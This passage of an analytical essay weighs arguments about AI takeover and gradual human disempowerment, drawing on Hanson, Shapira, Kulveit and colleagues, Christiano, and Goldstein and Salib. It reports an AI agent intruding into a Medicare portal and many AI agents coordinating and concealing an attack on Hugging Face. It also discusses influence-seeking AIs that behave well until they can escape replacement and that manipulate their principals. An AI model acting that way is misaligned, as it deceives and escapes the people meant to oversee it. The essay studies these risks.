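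He made an exception for a local takeover. If the danger appears suddenly, in one place, and nobody can influence it afterwards, people have to do the work beforehand. With an average wait of two centuries and no warning, the chance would be about 1 in 200 each year, which he thought high enough to justify doing something. He argued that steady progress would give much more warning, and that most innovation consists of many small steps. Academic citations, for example, are spread over many papers in every field, and the most cited papers receive only a small fraction of them.

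When to spend therefore depends largely on how soon the danger might come. Suppose a safety fund earns 5 percent a year, and a dollar does the same amount of good whenever it is spent before the danger arrives. Waiting a year then does more good on average if the chance of the danger arriving that year is below about 4.8 percent. The fund should wait if that chance is Hanson's 1 in 200, but spend now if it is 1 in 10. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and much of his case for waiting rests on that estimate.

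Money may also be a poor substitute for time. When people raised this with Hanson, he replied that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it. This is true of work that people can divide up. If a problem needs 1,000 years of one person's work, 200 researchers can solve it in five. But if it needs ten discoveries, each of which takes a year and builds on the one before, no number of researchers can finish in five years. Dai thought alignment involves philosophical problems of the second kind.

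### The debate with Shapira

Hanson defended waiting again in 2024 against Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira, in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, put his own probability of an AI catastrophe at around 50 percent and Hanson's below 1 percent. Shapira, in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, explains that Hanson reached his low figure by requiring seven things to go wrong together:

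- a weak AI improves itself enormously and quickly
- people fail to notice and stop it
- it becomes capable in many different fields
- it has goals and acts on them
- it does not obey its makers
- its values have moved away from theirs
- no other AI notices and opposes it

If each of the seven events has a 50 percent chance and they are independent, the probability that all of them happen is 0.8 percent. Shapira objected that they are not independent, because an AI that has improved enormously and wants something else is much more likely to have avoided being stopped. If the first event has a 50 percent chance and each of the others has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability is about 27 percent. Hanson asked what underlying event would make them all happen together. Shapira answered that a single general ability to reach goals would, and he expects this ability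 to rise far above the human level within one machine. Hanson attributes human success mainly to culture, which accumulates innovations and spreads them among many minds.

Events in 2026 bear on two of the seven items. OpenAI may have needed almost two months to find its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal, which would be slow if AIs were improving from week to week. Hanson had told Shapira that one clever AI might manipulate everybody "if there was only one of them", but that billions of AIs at similar levels would check each other. In the Hugging Face attack, most of the agents that might have opposed it joined in. Nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, so the number of AIs running is a poor guide to the number of independent rivals.

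The two men also disagreed about what would count as a warning. Hanson watches jobs. If machines began taking over tasks much faster than before, and the companies supplying them earned more to match, he would look closely at where it was happening. He expected any acceleration of the world economy to take about five years, long enough for people to notice. Shapira pointed out that other species had failed to keep humans in check, and suggested that AIs might break out of the human economy in the same way. Hanson replied that those species had no councils to monitor threats and no agencies to enforce rules. That difference is real, but it helps only if the institutions act faster than the threat grows. In his commentary after the debate, Shapira compared people who wait for the jobs data to tigers watching the Industrial Revolution. The tigers might notice the factories, but they can adapt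 only by evolving, which takes hundreds of thousands of years.

When Shapira mentioned his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland, Hanson agreed that law can change suddenly and that anyone planning to retire somewhere has to judge how long its laws will last. Shapira later decided that discussing law had been pointless, since they really disagreed about whether one mind could become vastly more intelligent than humanity. He conceded more than he needed to, because AI values can matter just as much in a world of many AIs if those AIs do not extend their law to humans (see the third row of the first table).

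Hanson told Shapira that the time to deal with a technology's problems is when it exists in a form that people can test. This rule gives less support for waiting than it did in 2019, because people can now test AI agents that break into computers and recruit one another. It still counts against work on machines that nobody can yet describe, but it favours studying those already built.

### What would count as the condition failing

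Premise 1 of Hanson's argument fails once one AI, or one group that controls many AIs, could defeat everyone else combined. Nobody could observe this directly until it was too late, so people have to look for earlier signs. Four measures are useful, though each can mislead: how often a new model takes the lead, how far openly available models lag behind the best ones, who controls the computing power, and how much AI research AIs do.

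The importance of a lead depends on how much work the leader can do with it, even if a change of leader every few months suggests that nobody is pulling away. If research ran at ten times its present speed, a three-month lead would allow as much research as thirty months at today's pace. Yudkowsky imagined ems that think ten thousand times as fast as humans, so that a lead of fifty minutes gives them almost a year to find the next improvement. Faster research would likewise let a developer do more before open models catch up. Comparisons of published models also miss whatever a developer keeps to itself, and the project that leaves Yudkowsky's sharing agreement would keep its work private.

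Computing power matters because a project with a lot of it needs a smaller advantage in skill to match everyone else combined. Suppose power equals resources multiplied by how well their owner uses them. A project with a share *s* of the world's resources then matches everyone else combined when it uses its resources (1 − *s*)/*s* times as well as they use theirs.

| Share of the world's resources | Advantage needed | Doublings needed |
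|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 1 billion times | 30 |
| 1% | 99 times | 6.6 |
| 10% | 9 times | 3.2 |
| 25% | 3 times | 1.6 |

Hanson's 2017 post is about projects near the top of this table, and his doubts are strongest there. Projects near the bottom need much less. A merger could move a company down the table, and a government could get there by taking over all the developers in its country. Premise 1 could then fail without a sudden leap in intelligence.

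The share of AI research that AIs do is the hardest of the four to interpret. If AIs do half of the work instantly and humans do the other half at their usual pace, research goes only twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2008 that automating one step in a factory helps little while people still control the others. A developer's research could therefore speed up only modestly for years and then very quickly as the last human tasks disappear. Hanson's record of automated jobs might give late warning for the same reason.

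A leading project would also have to manage without everybody else. Hanson argued in his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky" that futurists underestimate how much every producer depends on others. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade stay far ahead of them. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not have used it to conquer the world, because computers depend on a long chain of factories. But he expected advanced technology to remove this dependence by letting its owner make everything on the spot. Companies have some power over the leading developer as long as it has to buy chips, machinery and electricity that they could refuse to sell. They lose that power if the developer can supply itself, or can seize what it needs and keep it running.

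## Losing influence while the law still holds

If no project outgrows the rest, courts keep enforcing every title and contract, and machines never combine to shut humans out, then Hanson's four premises hold, and he would expect humans to retire in comfort. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans in such a world could still end up powerless, and perhaps extinct, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

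### Why institutions serve people

People influence economies, states and cultures partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply by being necessary. A government that lets its people starve runs out of taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Their argument has six steps:

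1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so because people steer them and because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. AI that can replace people weakens both of these influences.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful conduct, AIs will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread to the rest.
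6. Humans eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and may be unable to keep themselves alive.

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 percent of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Businesses mostly produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they can work.

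Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to carry them. A creed that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. AIs can now create and spread ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users published their conversations with it, and these became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. This did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

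States have needed people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this need helped bring about public schooling and the vote. It also limited what rulers could do, because police and soldiers come from the population and can refuse to act against it.

People can lose influence without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that does not, and a state may fall behind its rivals in the same way. Employers of humans also face payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that do not apply to AIs. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes automating it more attractive.

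*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while humans lose power. Voters who noticed their loss of power might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that did this alone would give up wealth and military strength, so the strongest states could end up as those whose citizens have the least power.

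They describe a milder outcome, in which humans stay rich but have little say in what the economy does, and a more severe one, in which humans cannot afford land, energy or food, or the supply chains that kept them alive have disappeared. They compare the milder outcome to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more and better art than ever but have little influence on the states around them.

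### From wages to statutes

A hypothetical example shows how one change could lead to the next. A country taxes all income at 30 percent, and automation multiplies its output by ten while total wages fall by two thirds.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on AI firms and other capital | 12 | 294 |
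| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 2% |

A general strike threatens most of the government's income before automation but only 2 percent of it afterwards, when AI firms that move abroad could take nearly all the rest with them. Ministers have good reason to keep schools and hospitals running while the budget depends on skilled, healthy workers, but they have more reason to look after the electricity supply once the budget depends on data centres.

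If the government pays out half of its revenue, people receive 150, two and a half times what they used to earn. But they used to fund the government, and now they depend on it for money. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". Using the state to correct the economy makes everyone depend on the state just when it has less reason to listen to them.

AI firms can then use their profits to influence the law, as tobacco companies did for decades. They might ask for priority access to electricity during shortages, or for the power to force landowners to sell farmland at market price. Legislators could defend each request by arguing that it raises the revenue that funds everybody's payments. If AIs also draft the statutes, citizens may need AIs to explain them. Even if the courts apply the law correctly, human owners could be forced to sell their land for full compensation and then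 find that the money no longer buys enough food.

The last step of this chain depends on who owns the firms. If most citizens hold shares in them, a law written for the taxpayers also serves most citizens. The interests of the two groups diverge only if ownership is concentrated in a few people or in the AIs themselves. Even those owners may not keep their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. This is evidence that owners can lose influence, but not that they lose their livelihood.

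### States that live on oil

Some governments already live on money that most of their citizens do nothing to produce. Political economists call them *rentier states*, and the usual examples are the oil states of the Gulf. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited a book on them in 1987. A government with enough oil income does not need to tax its people, so they take less part in politics. It can also buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that live on AI profits to become similarly independent of their citizens.

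Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future. They note that Beblawi's definition requires that the money come from outside the domestic economy and that only a small part of the population be involved in collecting it. A Gulf state owns its oil and sells it abroad with the help of a few citizens. A state that taxes privately owned AIs would still need the cooperation of their owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, much as workers can strike. Goldstein and Salib also point to Norway, whose government remains highly responsive to voters despite the country's great oil wealth.

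The first distinction, between foreign and domestic income, may matter less than the second. A government can ignore most people if it doesn't need them, whether its money comes from foreign oil buyers or domestic data centres. Automated firms might need even fewer people than an oil field does. The owners' threat to stop production is also only as strong as their control of the machines, which a government with its own automated police could seize.

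Norway is better evidence for Goldstein and Salib, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still relies on human workers, officials and soldiers. It shows that oil wealth need not destroy an established democracy, but it does not show that a democracy would survive if it no longer needed people for anything. Both papers argue this point from examples and definitions, and neither measures how much less responsive governments become to citizens as oil revenue rises.

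### Systems that pursue what people can measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019), six years before Kulveit and colleagues did. He started from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A machine can try thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. It cannot use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure whether it has succeeded.

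People therefore give machines goals that substitute for what people want. A police force, for example, might aim to reduce reported crime instead of crime itself. Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60 percent of them. Preventing 100 crimes cuts reports by 60. Discouraging victims so that they report only half of crimes cuts reports by 100. If both cost the same, a system designed only to minimize reports will discourage victims.

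People can correct such faults for a while by noticing them and choosing better measures. Christiano expected this to become too hard as the systems grew more complex, so people would have to leave the correcting to machines too. He doubted there would be a moment when everybody agreed things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for some time.

One of his examples bears directly on Hanson's fourth premise. It is easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Investors might have fully secure title to shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into believing they had succeeded.

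The second half of the post concerns AIs that seek influence for its own sake. Training might produce some by accident, and they would be hard to detect because behaving well is the best way for them to gain influence. They would be useful and harmless as long as people could still replace them. Christiano feared that a war, cyberattack or natural disaster would cause many automated systems to fail together, after which such AIs would no longer have a reason to cooperate. People could also lose control quietly. Generals might give an order, find that nobody carried it out, and discover that their attempts to respond failed for the same reason.

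### Whether cleverer agents serve people worse

Hanson replied within a month, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Economists call a person who hires help a *principal* and the helper an *agent*. The principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent can sometimes earn more than the principal would otherwise have to pay. This extra is called an *agency rent*. Hanson thought rents would plausibly grow in proportion to the work. If AIs doubled what people gained from hiring agents, people might also lose about twice as much in rents.

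Hanson read Christiano as claiming that rents and failures would grow so much faster than gains that hiring smarter agents would leave people catastrophically worse off. He knew of nothing in the economics of agency to support this, although Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers that mention principals and agents. Economists usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and the rents in their models are still modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help running a kingdom, and doubted that the child would be worse off with more capable ministers to choose from.

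Stuart Armstrong took up the example in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably killed him. In the Thai kingdom of Ayutthaya, the ten-year-old king Athitayawong reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom courts and rivals can punish. Hanson's reply therefore assumes that institutions will be able to punish AIs.

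A reader objected that Armstrong had picked out the failures. The useful comparison is between how often ministers deposed child monarchs and how often they deposed adult ones. If the rates were equal, a wide gap in ability between ruler and minister would not seem to add much danger. Armstrong replied that he had mentioned child rulers mainly because Hanson had, and had chosen deposition as a kind of failure that economists seldom list. Nobody in the exchange gave figures for either group.

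Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the economics in more detail in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). After an extensive search and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Principal-agent models also depend heavily on their exact assumptions, so results about one kind of job may not apply to another. Most assume that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the existing work provides little evidence about AI either way.

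They also asked Christiano whether his story required enormous rents. He said ordinary rents would be enough, because AIs could save them and gradually gain a larger share of influence over the future. Both men could be right. Suppose the world's capital doubles repeatedly and humans own all of it at first, but AI managers keep a tenth of what human capital earns and reinvest it. Hiring the managers makes humans richer with every doubling, but the human share of capital shrinks. After 20 doublings humans are about 376,000 times richer than at the start and own 36 percent of everything. After 50 doublings they own 8 percent.

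Rents might be much smaller than a tenth. Wei Dai commented that competition should remove them, since agents would underbid one another. Carlier and Davidson accepted that they had been too definite, and changed their text to say that AIs *could* earn rents. AIs are easy to copy, which should make competition among them fierce. Hanson's own list of what makes agents hard to manage includes being hard to replace, which AIs are not. But it also includes being able to hide what they do and coordinate easily, and the AIs that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did both.

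Hanson protested that he had never called the literature strong evidence against Christiano. He had said only that people who think AI is radically different from other agents should have to argue for it, and he suggested that they build their own models. That is a fair demand of someone who predicts huge rents, but it does not address the version in which AIs earn ordinary rents and later use them to cause harm. Whether AIs could use the influence those rents give them against humans depends on Armstrong's question about institutions.

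### The case from industrial history

Goldstein and Salib think institutions would cope, and they compare those who doubt it to Karl Marx. Marx saw real dangers in industrialisation: pressure on wages, growing fortunes and concentrated power. He concluded that capitalism was heading for a crisis that only a new kind of society could resolve. Goldstein and Salib reply that wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower, and more people share political power. Property and freedom of contract produced growth, and democratic governments built welfare states for people growth would have left behind. Nobody could have predicted the details, such as a country of coal miners coming to employ ultrasound technicians.

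They expect something similar with AI, for four reasons:

1. Voters do not want to starve. If most of them lose their wages, a majority will demand redistribution.
2. People who receive this money will spend it, so businesses will still produce what people want.
3. Redistribution also lets more people buy a share of the AIs, and the government then depends on many owners for its taxes.
4. Even if one company owned every AI, voters could tax it heavily, regulate it or take it over.

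The fourth reason draws on *selectorate theory*, which explains leaders' behavior by how many supporters they need to stay in power. A leader with $10 billion to spend and 1,000 essential supporters can give each of them $10 million. If the leader needs 5 million supporters, the same budget comes to only $2,000 each, and spending it on roads, schools and hospitals that everyone can use will probably win more support. Goldstein and Salib think a majority could go on taxing a few AI owners indefinitely, and note that liberal societies have kept high tax rates on their top earners.

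The second reason is a good answer to the fear that markets will stop serving people. If redistribution gives humans half of all income, they can do half of all spending. The fourth reason fits poorly with Hanson's argument because it protects humans by making property less secure. He hoped that machines would respect human property titles for fear of setting a precedent for seizing property, but voters who had just taken over the world's most productive company would already have set that precedent.

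All four reasons assume that leaders will keep obeying election results, and this is their weakest step. Elsewhere in the paper, Goldstein and Salib use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why elites ever agreed to do so. When the poor might revolt, the rich offer to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to withdraw the offer once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because taking the vote back requires either broad consent or a coup.

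Coups have so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. They would need far fewer people if machines did those jobs and followed orders. Goldstein and Salib admit that better surveillance might make revolt harder, but think the overall effect could go either way. New weapons might make ordinary citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and AIs might have their own quarrels with leaders and demand a share of tax revenue. But rulers who fear dangerous citizens may respond with more surveillance rather than more democracy, and AIs may bargain only for themselves.

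The comparison with Marx has the same weakness. Industrial workers could stop the factories, and armies needed their sons. Liberal institutions have handled enormous economic change while nearly everyone was useful to the state, a condition Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. Machine soldiers that refused illegal orders, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, could replace part of the old restraint on the state, but they would not prevent a legislature from lawfully weakening the vote.

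The two papers also give nearly opposite advice about AI property. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting what AIs may own and how they take part in markets, taxing AI revenue more heavily, and using AI delegates to represent people's interests at machine speed. They regard the limits mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence. Goldstein and Salib stand by their earlier proposal to give legal rights to AIs with goals of their own, but would restrict these AIs' votes, because anyone able to copy AIs cheaply could otherwise buy an election. If AIs can own property but have few votes, human influence depends on elections continuing to restrain those who own most of the wealth.

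### Retirement or something worse

Hanson might see much of this as ordinary change. In his reply to Christiano, he mentioned the well-known concern that AIs might save their earnings and eventually control most capital. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes a later essay in which he repeats his comparison with immigrants and the young, and writes that the issue seems to him "much more about change in general than about AI in particular".

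That describes the milder result well. Humans who are rich but have little say are in much the same position as retirees, and Hanson accepted this from the start. Kulveit and colleagues would call it an enormous loss even if nobody lived any worse than today. They and Hanson disagree about how much it matters who directs the future.

The comparison with generations is much less useful for judging the severe result. The old have always handed over to people with the same bodily needs. Young workers also need food, clean water, breathable air and hospitals, so societies maintain these anyway and the old share in them. Machines need electricity and chips instead, so in an economy that runs on machine labour, farms and hospitals would survive only if humans could pay for them or vote for them. No generation has yet had to rely on money and votes alone. Hanson's account of retirement leaves out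 this danger.

Once nobody needs human work, the outcome depends on whether human property and votes still bind whoever controls the police and the army. If they do, humans lose control of the future but keep a good living, as Hanson expected. Otherwise, a series of valid laws could take away that living too, and humans would be unable to win it back through strikes, tax revolts or mutinies.
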